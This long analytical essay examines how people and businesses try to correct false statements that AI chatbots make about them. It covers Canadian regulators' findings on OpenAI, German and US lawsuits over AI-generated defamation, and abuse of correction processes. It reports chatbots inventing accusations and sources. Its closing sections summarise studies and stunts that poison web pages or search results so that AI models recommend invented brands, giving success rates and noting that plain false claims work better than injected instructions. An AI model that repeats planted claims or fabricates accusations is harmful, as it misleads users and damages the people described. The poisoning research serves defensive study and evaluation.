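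Much like the GDPR, Canada's federal law requires personal information to be as accurate as necessary for its purpose. OpenAI described its purpose as producing relevant text by predicting the next likely word. If regulators accepted that purpose, a developer could defend almost any false statement, because a plausible falsehood would also serve it. The regulators looked instead at what OpenAI allows people to do with ChatGPT. Someone writing a wedding speech can tolerate more mistakes than someone assessing a job application, but both need to know how far they can trust its statements about people.

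OpenAI couldn't tell the regulators how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right about people, because it had never measured this. It offered a study that put ChatGPT's error rate at 3%, but the study had tested how well chatbots summarise a document they have been given. In OpenAI's own tests on subjects such as history and computer code, GPT-4 was right about 70% to 80% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 19 percentage points less often. The regulators concluded that 20% to 50% of the answers were wrong. OpenAI objected, fairly, that these tests didn't measure accuracy about people, but it had no figure for that to offer instead.

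OpenAI later measured how accurate its models are about people. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people that it designed to draw out errors, its models averaged 41% accuracy without web access, ranging from 15.5% to 70%. In a different test, GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model, wrote biographies of notable people with an error rate of 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. The two results aren't comparable, because a model writing a biography can leave out whatever it is unsure of. Neither is strong evidence of how accurate the models are about private people such as Holmen.

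The regulators also thought OpenAI's warnings were too weak. A line advising users to check important information appeared in small grey print at the bottom of the page, away from the answer. In one of the regulators' tests, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had worked on a certain research project and stood by the claim when they questioned it.

Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rules in federal and Alberta law and, in some circumstances, those in British Columbia law. Quebec's regulator made no finding, because its accuracy rule applies only when an organisation uses the information to make a decision about someone. A chatbot could therefore falsely tell a curious neighbour that Holmen was a murderer without breaking Quebec's rule.

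### How OpenAI handles a correction request

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators how it handles correction requests. It first checks that the information relates to the person making the request, and asks for details such as links to the conversations. It then tests whether the model produces the disputed statement. If it does, staff assess the case individually, taking into account whether the person is a public figure. If they agree that the statement is false, OpenAI may try to correct it by training the model further. If that doesn't work, it puts the person's name or other details on a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from answering questions about them or including them in an answer. Users discovered this kind of block in 2024, when ChatGPT couldn't write certain names.

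The regulators accepted that OpenAI could hardly guarantee that a false statement would never return, and that blocking might sometimes be the only option. But they objected that OpenAI neither corrects nor blocks information when it can't confirm that the information is about the person complaining. This often happens to people with common names, whom a chatbot is also most likely to confuse with someone else. OpenAI gave the regulators no figures on how many requests fail at this stage. The regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct information about themselves.

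OpenAI may also fail to reproduce the statement when it tests the model. If the false fine appears in one answer out of twenty, OpenAI has only about a 40% chance of seeing it in ten tries, so it would help if Marchetti saved the conversation.

During the investigation, OpenAI introduced two measures. After someone asks for a correction, OpenAI can nudge ChatGPT to search the web whenever a user asks about that person. It can also block a single false detail about a public figure without blocking the rest of the answer. The regulators decided that these and other steps now gave people an adequate way to correct ChatGPT's answers, and the federal regulator declared this part of the complaint "conditionally resolved".

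That conclusion may be too optimistic. The regulators tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, so they relied on the company's description of how the new measures work. A web search helps people whom reliable pages describe correctly, but it would help someone like the bookseller Chanel Bush less, since her correct Google listing didn't prevent the error. For a private person with no web presence, a search may find nothing, and the chatbot would have to respond that it has no information. OpenAI described the more precise block only for public figures, so a private person may still have to choose between a false answer and no answer.

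### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it had mostly complied with the law, but it made several commitments. It would publish and promote a blog post for Canadians, with a link to an article about ChatGPT's accuracy, and explain more fully where its training data comes from. Within six months, it would make the personal data that users can download easier to read and tell users how to challenge its accuracy. It would also test a rule against revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives, and send the regulators evidence of its progress every three months.

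These commitments fall short of the regulators' recommendations, which were that OpenAI measure how accurate ChatGPT is about people, display the result, and either give a source for each personal fact or mark the facts that have none. Marking unsourced facts would have helped subjects, because a reader who saw that nothing supported the claim about Marchetti's fine might have doubted it before she had to complain. OpenAI's commitments also don't include measuring how often a corrected error comes back.

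### How often do requests succeed?

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people ask AI developers for corrections, or how many get them. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that people rarely ask to see what its training data contain about them, but it gave no recent numbers. Even a high success rate would be hard to interpret, since OpenAI could count blocking a person's name as a success when that person wanted a correct answer.

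Regulators' own figures are too broad to fill the gap. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,160 new cases, 45% more than the year before. These range from marketing emails to hospital records and include requests for advice. The Commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints that year, the category noyb's two cases belong to. Many of the new complaints were longer and more complicated because people had used AI to write them. Chatbots may therefore be helping people complain about false answers while lengthening the wait for a decision.

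noyb had 460 cases of its own pending, and one of its analyses found that only 1.3% of cases in Europe end in a fine. This partly reflects slow enforcement, which noyb has campaigned against for years, but an authority can also order a correction without fining anyone. The Irish authority reported 163 settlements in cross-border cases in 2025. Some of them could have involved AI answers, so the lack of published decisions doesn't prove that no subject has ever got a false statement corrected.

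Still, none of the three complaints against OpenAI is known to have led to a decision, or to a model that a regulator has tested and found correct. Regulators have obtained request forms, blocks and extra web searches, which can keep a false claim from readers without changing what the model has learned. If Marchetti lived in Milan and complained today, she could expect a reply within a month. She would need to prove her identity, show OpenAI the false answer and supply her register extract. ChatGPT might then look up the restaurant's owner before answering, or stop answering questions about her.

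## Lawsuits over false AI statements about people and businesses

The GDPR protects only people, so a company can't use it to get a false statement corrected. The company can sue instead, and so can a person who doesn't want to wait for a regulator. Court files are useful evidence about subject checks because they often record how the subject found the statement, what the subject told the AI company, and whether the false statement reappeared.

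### A scam warning about the wrong company

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews linked two Munich publishers to fraud. One runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and the other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "yes" and described subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid, and frequent name changes. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning didn't mention either publisher.

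Google didn't alert the publishers. The regional court's file (LG München I, 2026) contains emails in which a Mr K. sent copies of the overviews to a Mr S., so the publishers probably found out because somebody happened to search. On 2 February their lawyers sent Google a letter and emailed a copy. Google replied the same day that it couldn't handle complaints at that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

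Later searches brought up different overviews, including one that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. But the publishers had already gone to court, and on 28 May the court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements. Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000.

### Why the court blamed Google

German courts require an ordinary search engine to act only when someone points out an obvious violation, because it can't investigate every page it links to. Google wanted the same treatment for AI Overviews. The court refused and treated the overview as Google's own statement, because the text had its own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that none of the linked pages made.

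Google also argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which can make the publisher liable even though readers could turn to the full story inside. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link before trusting an overview.

Users would also have struggled to catch this error. Someone who opened the law firm's article would have found a real warning about a real company, and couldn't easily have known that the company had no connection with Verlagshaus24, whereas the publishers knew this at once.

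The court didn't decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained more than once. It ruled that after a complaint, Google must check even if the error isn't obvious. Otherwise the subject of a false claim might have nobody to hold responsible, because the linked websites never made the claim.

The court also did not accept that the problem ended when the text stopped appearing. Google couldn't rule out that its system would produce the same statements again, and it hadn't signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if that happened. In a trade mark dispute over imitation perfumes, LG Berlin II (2026) likewise noted that the system writes a new answer each time, so nobody can reliably reproduce a given answer.

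### Requests that failed

The larger publisher objected to ten statements and won on eight. Its subsidiary objected to nine and won on seven, failing on the same two as the larger publisher.

One was a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collection business. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, so the publishers had to show that it was false. Their sworn statement didn't cover it. The other was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview included this claim, and the court wouldn't ban a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

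Google had to pay 80% of the court costs and 80% of the publishers' legal fees. Each publisher had to pay 10% of the court costs and 10% of Google's legal fees.

Not every successful request proves that the overview was wrong. For claims that seriously damage a reputation, German law puts the burden of proof on whoever makes them. Google produced customer reviews that complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service, but the court held that reviews by unknown people didn't prove anything. It therefore treated as false the claims that the publishers ignored letters and couldn't be reached by phone. The publishers' sworn statement is good evidence that they had no connection with the other company, but whether they answered the phone is less certain.

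In June a Google spokesperson told Xpert.Digital (2026) that the company disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that Google had one month to appeal and that it isn't known whether the company did. The order is provisional, and full proceedings could still follow.

### A doctor in Aachen

Four months later, a second German court expressly followed the Munich reasoning. On 28 August 2026, a colleague told a former chief physician at a university hospital what came up in a search for his name and the German word for suspension from work. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with a longer AI-written text, claimed that the doctor had harassed his secretary on a business trip, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and left with a six-figure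 payment. All of this concerned another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles that Google linked as sources didn't name the doctor.

He wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed, and a search with other terms brought up similar texts. On 24 September the Aachen Regional Court banned three versions of the statement (case 8 O 268/26). Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* notes that the court ruled without hearing Google first. The process took less than four weeks, far less time than any of the complaints to data protection regulators.

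The doctor's evidence was a sworn statement. The judges also happened to know that the criminal case had involved someone else, which made their decision easier than most. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the judges thought Google could have checked the complaint by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false.

That would be a risky way to judge complaints in general. Google's chatbot also apologised to the baker Amanda Herrfort, and a system that accepts honest complaints may accept dishonest ones too. A better test would have been to compare the text with the linked articles, since the result doesn't depend on who is complaining. None of the articles named the doctor, so they didn't support the accusation.

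Other German courts have reached similar results under different laws. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* discusses the Munich ruling alongside a Hamburg decision of September 2025 about a chatbot's false statement and two cases under competition law. In one, a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons about an AI Overview on penis enlargement. PPC Land reports that the judges found the text "ultimately not false" when they read it in full, though they accepted that Google could be liable for a false one. The surgeons were experts with a commercial interest, but the statement was about a medical procedure and not about them, so they lacked the Aachen doctor's kind of special knowledge.

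### Fault and notice in the United States

A German court can order a company to stop repeating a false statement even if the company did nothing wrong. In the US, someone who sues for defamation normally has to show that the publisher was at fault. A private person usually has to prove negligence (a lack of reasonable care), while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it.

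Malice is difficult to prove with a chatbot, because normally nobody at the company has read the statement before a user sees it. A report from the subject can change that, since staff then know about the statement and can investigate it. But American courts don't treat a denial by itself as proof of malice, because people deny true accusations too. A subject who sends evidence is therefore in a much stronger position than one who only objects.

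The radio host Mark Walters did not write to OpenAI before he sued it. In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. ChatGPT produced a false claim that that lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. Riehl soon found that the claim was wrong and didn't publish it.

A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that a reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he had reason to doubt it. She also found that Walters hadn't proved negligence or malice, and that he had suffered no harm. Georgia law also barred him from punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction.

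The Georgia and Munich courts disagreed less about warnings than it might seem, because ChatGPT warned Riehl during the conversation, whereas the Munich judges found no sign in the overview that it might be unreliable. Google now ends its overviews with a warning in small grey type, but TCI Law doubts it is prominent enough to change the result.

### Claims that survived a complaint

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, lost customers in late 2024 over a false statement on Google. Customers cancelling their contracts told the company they had read there that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The attorney general had sued several solar lenders but never Wolf River. The company says it tried Google's tools for correcting errors without success. It sued Google in March 2025 and is asking for at least $110 million.

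Google said it had fixed the problem quickly once it found out. But in November 2025 The New York Times reported that a search for complaints about Wolf River still produced a claim that the attorney general was suing the company. The case hadn't reached a trial by the end of that year.

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, learned of a false AI claim about himself from an opponent. In August 2024 a motorcycle dealership he had criticised posted a screenshot from Meta's chatbot, which stated that he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Starbuck and then his lawyers contacted Meta, which eventually stopped the chatbot from answering written questions about him. Its voice feature was still repeating the claim in April 2025, when he sued the company.

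Meta apologised and settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Meta's failure to fix an error it knew about amounted to malice.

In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google for at least $15 million. He alleged that its models had invented sexual assault accusations against him, along with sources to support them, and that he had been complaining since 2023. Google replied that most of the claims concerned an old chatbot, Bard, whose errors it had dealt with in 2023. In November it asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who was misled.

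| Case | Who alerted the subject | Notice before the lawsuit | Did the claim appear again after notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers | Probably someone who had searched | Letter, email and online form | Yes, in similar words |
| Aachen doctor | A colleague | Letter and email, then a lawyer's letter | Yes, with other search terms |
| Wolf River Electric | Customers | Google's reporting tools | Yes |
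| Starbuck v Meta | An opponent | Direct contact, then lawyers | Yes, in the voice feature |

In all four cases, the subject depended on someone else to see the statement first, and the statement kept appearing after a complaint. Most subjects probably depend on others in this way. But complaints may work more often than they did in these cases, because people rarely sue after a successful one.

### Volokh's proposal: tell the company, then hold it responsible

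Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in a 2023 article, *Large Libel Models?*, that once a company has been told its chatbot is producing a specific false accusation, it should have to block that statement or face liability for repeating it, because it can no longer plead ignorance. He thought that private people might also be able to sue over careless design without notifying the company first.

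His proposal works best for invented evidence. If a chatbot attributes an accusation to a newspaper article that doesn't exist, the company can discover that by searching for the article, without investigating the subject's life or taking the subject's word for anything. A complaint like the reporter Charlie Savage's about the nonexistent National Review article would be easy to settle this way.

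The claim that Rosa Marchetti was fined over hygiene is harder to check if the city's records aren't online, because the developer then has only her denial as evidence. The developer could block the claim until somebody produced a source, but this would also help owners with real fines, just as the credit agencies' rule of deleting unverified entries also helps people whose bad entries are accurate.

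Blocking a single claim is also difficult. Meta's block worked for written questions but failed for spoken ones. A company that took its duty seriously would have to test its block in every product that uses the chatbot.

### How liability changes a company's choices

Supporters of liability argue that companies ignore complaints because ignoring them is cheap. Suppose Marchetti disputes the fine, and complaints like hers are right 60% of the time, as in the earlier example with 1,000 claims. Checking her complaint would cost the developer $100 in staff time, while ignoring it would cost nothing without liability. Now suppose the developer is liable, and leaving up a false claim carries a 1% chance of a lawsuit that costs $50,000. Ignoring her complaint would then cost $300 on average (0.6 × 1% × $50,000), so the developer would have a reason to check it.

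But the developer could also delete the claim without checking it. It has little to lose by doing so, since few users will notice that an answer no longer mentions a fine. Liability makes the developer respond to Marchetti, but it may not make the developer care whether she is right. If it deleted every claim that drew such a complaint, 40% of the deleted claims would be true. People could exploit this by complaining about true claims they want removed.

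A developer could also avoid complaints by making its AI never criticise anyone, or by making it leave small businesses out of its answers. TCI Law raises a concern about the first approach. If someone receives a suspicious email and asks Google whether it is fraudulent, an AI that avoids all negative statements about companies will be useless. Under the second approach, a famous company would probably still appear in answers because users expect it to, but most users wouldn't notice that the Blue Heron was missing.

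The Munich ruling gives Google little reason to defend critical statements. The court accepted that Google has a right to free speech but gave that right less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm rather than from anyone's convictions. Google also had to prove the most damaging claims, and customer reviews weren't enough proof. A cautious lawyer might advise Google to leave bad reviews out of its overviews, even when hundreds of customers agree.

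Some evidence suggests that legal threats lead AI companies to act. OpenAI filtered out its false statements about the Australian mayor Brian Hood before his deadline, and Meta settled with Starbuck. TCI Law infers from the later Munich overviews that Google was able to stop the disputed statements after the lawyers' letter. But Google attributed the change to machine learning, and overviews vary anyway, so the letter may not have caused it.

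In the Aachen case, however, an earlier ruling against Google evidently had not made it check the doctor's complaint properly. The Munich court had already held Google responsible for its AI summaries when he complained, yet Google first rejected his complaint and then did nothing after his lawyer's letter. The Munich ruling was a single provisional one, which Google planned to appeal. Larger or final judgments might have more effect.

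The best evidence of excessive caution is the list of names that ChatGPT would not write and Meta's block on questions about Starbuck. These cases show that companies sometimes remove everything about a person to get rid of one false claim, but not that companies have started to avoid criticism of people who never complained. Researchers could test for such avoidance by asking about businesses with well-documented fines, in Germany and in a country without such rulings, and tracking how often the answers mention the fines.

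### The people who sue

The claimants in these cases include a publishing house with 12 imprints, a hospital's former chief physician, a radio host and an activist with a large following. They had money, lawyers or publicity, and most had a serious accusation to dispute. The New York Times counted at least six US defamation suits over AI-generated statements in about two years. Chatbots must have described far more people wrongly, but people have no reason to sue when a chatbot gets their employer or age wrong.

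The results of these lawsuits can't be used to estimate precision, because lawyers turn away weak cases, companies settle some of the strong ones, and a claimant can lose even though the statement was false, as Walters did. Recall must be close to zero, even for harmful errors.

Flattering errors hardly ever reach a court. The second competition case that Vetrugno discusses is a rare example in which someone other than the subject of the error sued. A German consumer association took a beauty clinic to court over what its website's chatbot told customers. The clinic's two managing directors work there as doctors, and neither is a recognised specialist in plastic surgery. The association could sue because German law lets certain registered organisations act for consumers. The Hamm Higher Regional Court held the clinic responsible in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice,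 which could lead to the first ruling by Germany's top civil court on who is responsible for a chatbot's statements.

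## Self-serving and deceptive corrections, and the safeguards against them

A chatbot developer that avoids lawsuits by deleting whatever people complain about is easy to exploit. Suppose the city really did fine the Blue Heron. Rosa Marchetti could deny it and ask the developer to remove the claim. She could also put an invented award on her website and wait for the chatbot to repeat it. A competitor could write to the developer in her name and report that the restaurant had closed. Checking the sender's identity would expose the competitor but not catch Marchetti's own lies, so a developer needs different safeguards for different kinds of abuse.

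### Denying debts that are real

Credit files provide some of the best evidence on people who dispute true facts, because lenders keep records of the debts. In the US, a victim of identity theft can have the thief's debts removed from her credit file. Some borrowers falsely claim identity theft to hide their own debts, a practice lenders call credit washing.

An opinion article in American Banker reports that some banks receive 1,000 to 2,000 disputes a month, an estimated 95% or more of them bogus. SentiLink, which sells fraud detection to lenders, puts the share at over 90% for some lenders. These figures come from the lenders' side, and lenders have a stake in calling claims frivolous. TransUnion, one of the three national credit agencies, reports that claims of identity theft or fraud hid 272% more valid accounts than a year earlier, but a growth rate doesn't show what share of all claims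 were false.

Hiding real debts misleads the next lender. TransUnion found that 26% of borrowers with a written-off debt hidden from their files soon defaulted on a new loan, compared with 6% of borrowers with clean files. But lenders hide many of these debts themselves, so false disputes account for only part of the difference.

Independent evidence is more favourable to people who report identity theft. *Financial Fraud Through the Lens of Extended Fraud Alerts* (Blascak, Cheney and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had placed a long-lasting warning on their credit files. Their credit scores rose by 12 points, and they repaid loans as well as before or better. If most of them had been hiding bad debts, they would probably have done worse. But people who place these warnings may differ from people who dispute a debt, and the research began before the recent surge in claims.

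Sometimes the borrower doesn't know about the false claim. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) sued the operators of several credit repair websites, which advertised an average credit score gain of 120 points. According to Lassen News' *FTC stops sprawling credit repair scheme that scammed consumers*, the operators disputed legitimate debts and sometimes filed identity theft reports without telling their clients.

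The deadline for settling disputes gives people another reason to contest accurate information. Kiplinger's *The Hidden Credit Report Crisis That Could Cost You Thousands* describes how credit repair companies send the agencies huge numbers of disputes, because an agency that misses the deadline must remove even an accurate entry. An AI developer that deleted every claim it hadn't checked by a deadline would create the same incentive.

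Honest people suffer when authorities respond to this abuse. Kiplinger reports that almost half the volunteers in one investigation found errors in their credit files, yet the US consumer finance regulator has changed its complaint process because of what it calls a high number of illegitimate claims. NCLC (2026), a consumer law organisation, describes how a court cleared the credit agencies of responsibility for failing to correct an identity theft victim's file.

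### Asking Google to hide true pages

Since 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask search engines to remove certain results for their names. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) explains that this *delisting* removes the link only from searches for the person's name and leaves the page online. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* notes that the right also covers pages that are irrelevant or no longer relevant. So a request to hide a true page can be legitimate, and a refusal doesn't mean that the person lied.

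Google refuses many requests to delist pages. BetaNews' *Google rejects most Right To Be Forgotten requests* gives a refusal rate of 58.7% for the first year, when people sent 254,271 requests about 922,638 pages. Over a later eight-year period, people asked Google to delist more than 5.6 million pages and it agreed to about half, according to Zee Business' *FB, X & YouTube pages most delisted from Google Search*. These figures don't show how often Google decides correctly.

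Most people who make right-to-be-forgotten requests are not powerful. Fortune (2015) reports that more than 95% of over 220,000 early requests came from ordinary people, not criminals, politicians or other public figures. ITPro's *Google receives 2.4 million right to be forgotten requests* reports that in Google's study of 2.4 million pages, private individuals had submitted 85% of them, while politicians and government officials had submitted 33,937, or about 1.4%. Removing even a small share of pages can do a lot of harm if they include reporting on corruption.

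Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports that Poles sent nearly 24,200 such requests in 2025, up from about 13,800 in 2024. Most were about links to supposedly false content. If AI developers offered a form as well known as the one for search results, they might need many more reviewers than the number of complaints they get now suggests.

### How much proof to demand

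A developer needs evidence from outside the complaint to tell a false denial from an honest one. California has detailed rules on this for companies that hold personal information. The state's privacy law required its regulator to include steps against fraud (CPPA, 2022). The rules would need some adapting for chatbots, but they deal with much the same problem.

Under the current rules (CPPA, 2026), a company must consider what kind of information is in dispute, how it got the information and what documents either side has. It may refuse a correction if the information is more likely than not accurate. If the company isn't the source and has no supporting documents, the person's word may be enough. If the company has documents, it may ask the person for documentation too, though it may ask for less when the information harms them.

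This flexibility helps people who can't prove a negative. If a chatbot invented Marchetti's fine, the developer has no document showing she was fined, so it could take her word that she wasn't. As the earlier example with 1,000 claims showed, that is reasonable only if owners are much more likely to dispute invented fines than real ones. If they aren't, the developer might reject Marchetti's correction because other owners had lied.

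California also limits repeated complaints. A company can refuse the same correction for six months unless the person supplies new documents. It can also refuse a request that it reasonably believes is fraudulent or abusive, but it has to document that belief and explain it to the person. An honest person can then respond to the company's reasons, although the explanation may also help a dishonest person revise the request.

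Companies must also make sure that a corrected fact stays corrected. For example, a company that buys information from a data broker must stop the broker's next delivery from overwriting the correction.

The main evidence that requiring proof reduces abuse is an American Banker report that fraud and identity theft claims rose 50% at some banks after the FTC began accepting identity theft reports without evidence in 2017. Some of the extra claims may have come from real victims who lacked proof, so the rise doesn't show how many false claims the old rule prevented.

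A demand for documents is hardest on private people. If a chatbot falsely says a man lost his job for misconduct, he may need a letter from a former employer who dislikes him. California restricts what companies can do with such documents, but he still has to hand them over.

### Auditing accepted corrections

A developer can estimate how often people deceive it by investigating a random sample of the corrections it has accepted. Suppose it accepts 10,000 corrections a year, investigates 200 of them thoroughly and finds that 12 were false. The best estimate is that 6% of the year's accepted corrections, or about 600, were false. With a sample this small, the true number could reasonably be from 350 to 1,000.

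Audits measure deception better than they deter it. If hiding a real fine is worth $1,000 to a restaurant and the developer audits 2% of corrections, the penalty would have to exceed $50,000 to make lying unprofitable on average, even if every audit exposed the lie. A developer can't fine anyone, but it can restore the claim about the fine, trust the owner less in future, and audit corrections more often when they are worth more to the people who requested them.

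A developer should audit some refused complaints as well as accepted corrections, because checking only the accepted ones would miss honest people whom it turned away. The FTC's credit study is a partial model for this, since its researchers went back to people whose disputes remained unresolved. However, honest people who are audited may have to find their documents a second time.

### Complaints from people who don't exist

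The Spanish company Eliminalia removed unwelcome information from the internet for paying clients. *The Gravediggers* (Rueckert, 2023) describes what journalists learned from its leaked files. OCCRP's *Eliminalia* puts the leak at nearly 50,000 documents, and Rappler reports that they named about 1,500 clients in 50 countries. Eliminalia's lawyers accused the journalists of bias and declined to answer their questions.

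Company records show that between 2015 and 2021 Eliminalia sent thousands of false copyright complaints under invented company names, each claiming that a critical news article had copied an earlier one. Qurium's *Dark Ops Undercovered* explains that since at least 2017 Eliminalia had been copying articles and backdating the copies so that the originals looked plagiarised. Qurium, which hosts websites for news organisations, also found hundreds of Eliminalia sites that automatically republished real news but left out stories Eliminalia's clients disliked.

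Eliminalia used data protection law in a similar way. Qurium traced a web address apparently registered only to send false GDPR complaints. Rest of World's *Exposed documents reveal how the powerful clean up their digital past* describes one complaint about an article in The Elephant, a Kenyan publication. The sender gave a street address meant to look like the European Commission's, but it belonged to a rented office in Brussels.

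These investigations are good evidence of how one company, Eliminalia, worked, but they don't show what share of all takedown notices are fake or how many of Eliminalia's notices succeeded.

Business listings can be used for a similar fraud. Someone who convinced Google that he owned the Blue Heron could replace the phone number on its listing with his own and take its bookings, and an AI summary might then repeat his number. Google therefore asks people to verify that they represent a business before letting them manage its profile, for instance with a code sent to the business or a video of the premises.

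### Proving who is complaining

A chatbot developer could use a verified business profile in the same way. If Marchetti already controls the Blue Heron's profile, she could send complaints through it, and the competitor who claimed to be her would find it harder to impersonate her. This is a good safeguard against impostors, but it shows only who is speaking. Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, the company with the apparently fictional award, legally exists and might well pass such a check. Verification also doesn't guarantee that an AI will use what the owner says, as Chanel Bush found with her bookshop's listing.

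California lets a company refuse a correction if it can't verify the person's identity. According to Prighter's *General Rules Regarding Verification*, the company can't charge for the check, and it should try to check identity using information that isn't in dispute. Otherwise someone correcting a wrong address might fail the check because they gave the right one.

An identity check doesn't stop everyone who complains in somebody else's name. A credit repair company may already have its client's documents, so it could pass the check without telling her what it was sending. The developer could reduce this risk by contacting the subject directly before acting on an agent's complaint, but this would slow down people who have a good reason to use a lawyer.

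Verification also excludes some honest people. A private person may have no public profile or official document that links her to a chatbot's description of her. A passport doesn't show which of several people with the same name the chatbot described. People hiding from a violent former partner may not want to send anyone their current address.

The fake complaint about The Elephant suggests another safeguard, notifying the other side. Qurium hosted the article, so it received the complaint and had a reason to investigate the address. Before deleting a claim about a disputed fine, a developer could likewise contact the newspaper that reported it. The newspaper might have proof, or it might discover that it had made a mistake.

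This is harder when a chatbot's claim has no identifiable source. It could also hurt private people, since a woman who complained about an old story would remind the newspaper that it existed. The developer could avoid some of this harm by asking the newspaper for evidence without revealing who had complained.

### Planting praise on a website

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that named him the best hot dog eater among technology journalists. It cited a South Dakota contest that had never taken place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim, Germain told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Checking the claim with Germain could not have caught the error, because he had planted it.

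The test was easy to pass, since hardly anyone else had written about the topic. But businesses do the same thing for money. PPC Land reports that by May 2025, search specialists had noticed that a company could get an AI Overview to call it the best in its field by publishing an article that said so.

Chinese state television tested this with a fictitious smart wristband called Apollo-9. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that its journalists uploaded more than a dozen promotional articles to a marketing service, and within hours two mainstream AI models recommended the wristband. Three days later, several platforms were recommending it, according to China Media Project (2026). The makers of two Chinese chatbots said that such services had not affected their systems.

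### How large is the effect?

A business gains little by merely rewriting its web pages to be more visible in AI answers. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which rewriting a page made it up to 40% more visible. But Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested such changes on more than 1,900 questions and found that most had little effect. A page's position in the search results mattered much more, and the gains shrank as competitors made the same changes.

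Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from about two million citations in AI answers about business software. Their company works in this field, so it had little reason to play down what such changes can do. They found that popular tweaks, such as adding an FAQ, had little effect when they compared pages on the same website. Companies' own pages, including competitors' pages, made up 39% of the pages ChatGPT cited and 14% of those Gemini cited. Self-praise may therefore reach some chatbots' answers more easily than others'.

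False claims can have a much larger effect than polishing. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) changed one page in a set of saved search results to try to move a chosen business to the top of an AI's recommendations. They succeeded in 62 of 124 trials across two Claude models, and the successful changes worked about 80% of the time when repeated in new conversations. Plain claims about a business's ranking generally worked better than instructions to the model, so a filter that looked only for hidden instructions would miss many of the successful changes.

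These findings probably overstate what one restaurant could do in practice. The altered page was already among the results the model read, but a real owner would first have to get her page into them. Each trial also allowed up to 20 attempts, with feedback after each one.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested 12 models with search results about 225 products and services. They replaced the name of a real brand with an invented one and counted how often the models recommended the invented brand. When they altered only the first result, this happened in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. Altering the top three raised the range to 13% to 74%. A single altered page lower in the results had almost no effect.

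With three altered pages, the models recommended the invented name in 82% of cases for dining, the worst category, but only 23% for phones and computers. Luo and Chen found that models resisted the fake brands better where they already agreed on which brands were good. Models have learned about the major phone makers but probably not about the restaurants in one district of Shenzhen. Some models also made up support for the fake brands, such as praise from online communities that the altered pages never mentioned.

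Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents*, ran a similar test on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They planted promotional material among real search results, and 13 models endorsed it in 0% to 31% of cases. Four of the models also appeared in Luo and Chen's test, with very different results:

| Model | Recommended an invented brand (Luo and Chen) | Endorsed a planted claim (Chen and colleagues) |
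|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 9% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model in one test and the least resistant in the other. Luo and Chen changed a name in otherwise genuine pages and gave the models a fixed set of search results, while Chen and colleagues wrote new promotional text and let the models search again. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on a good score in only one test. Newer models may also behave differently in both.

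### Asking for agreement from other sources

Luo and Chen also tested safeguards, including a rule that at least four of the ten pages must mention a brand before the model can recommend it. This removed 90% of the invented brands but also 63% of the legitimate recommendations. Allowing only brands that the model would have named without searching removed 95% of the invented brands and 68% of the legitimate recommendations. Either rule would probably hide the Blue Heron, since few pages mention a small restaurant and the model may never have learned about it.

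A gentler option was to put the most trustworthy kinds of website first. Across six models, this reduced recommendations of invented brands from 50% to 42% of cases without discarding any real brands. But Luo and Chen counted a brand's own website among the most trustworthy and sites where anyone can post as the least trustworthy. That order would help against fake reviews but could make brands' self-praise more effective.

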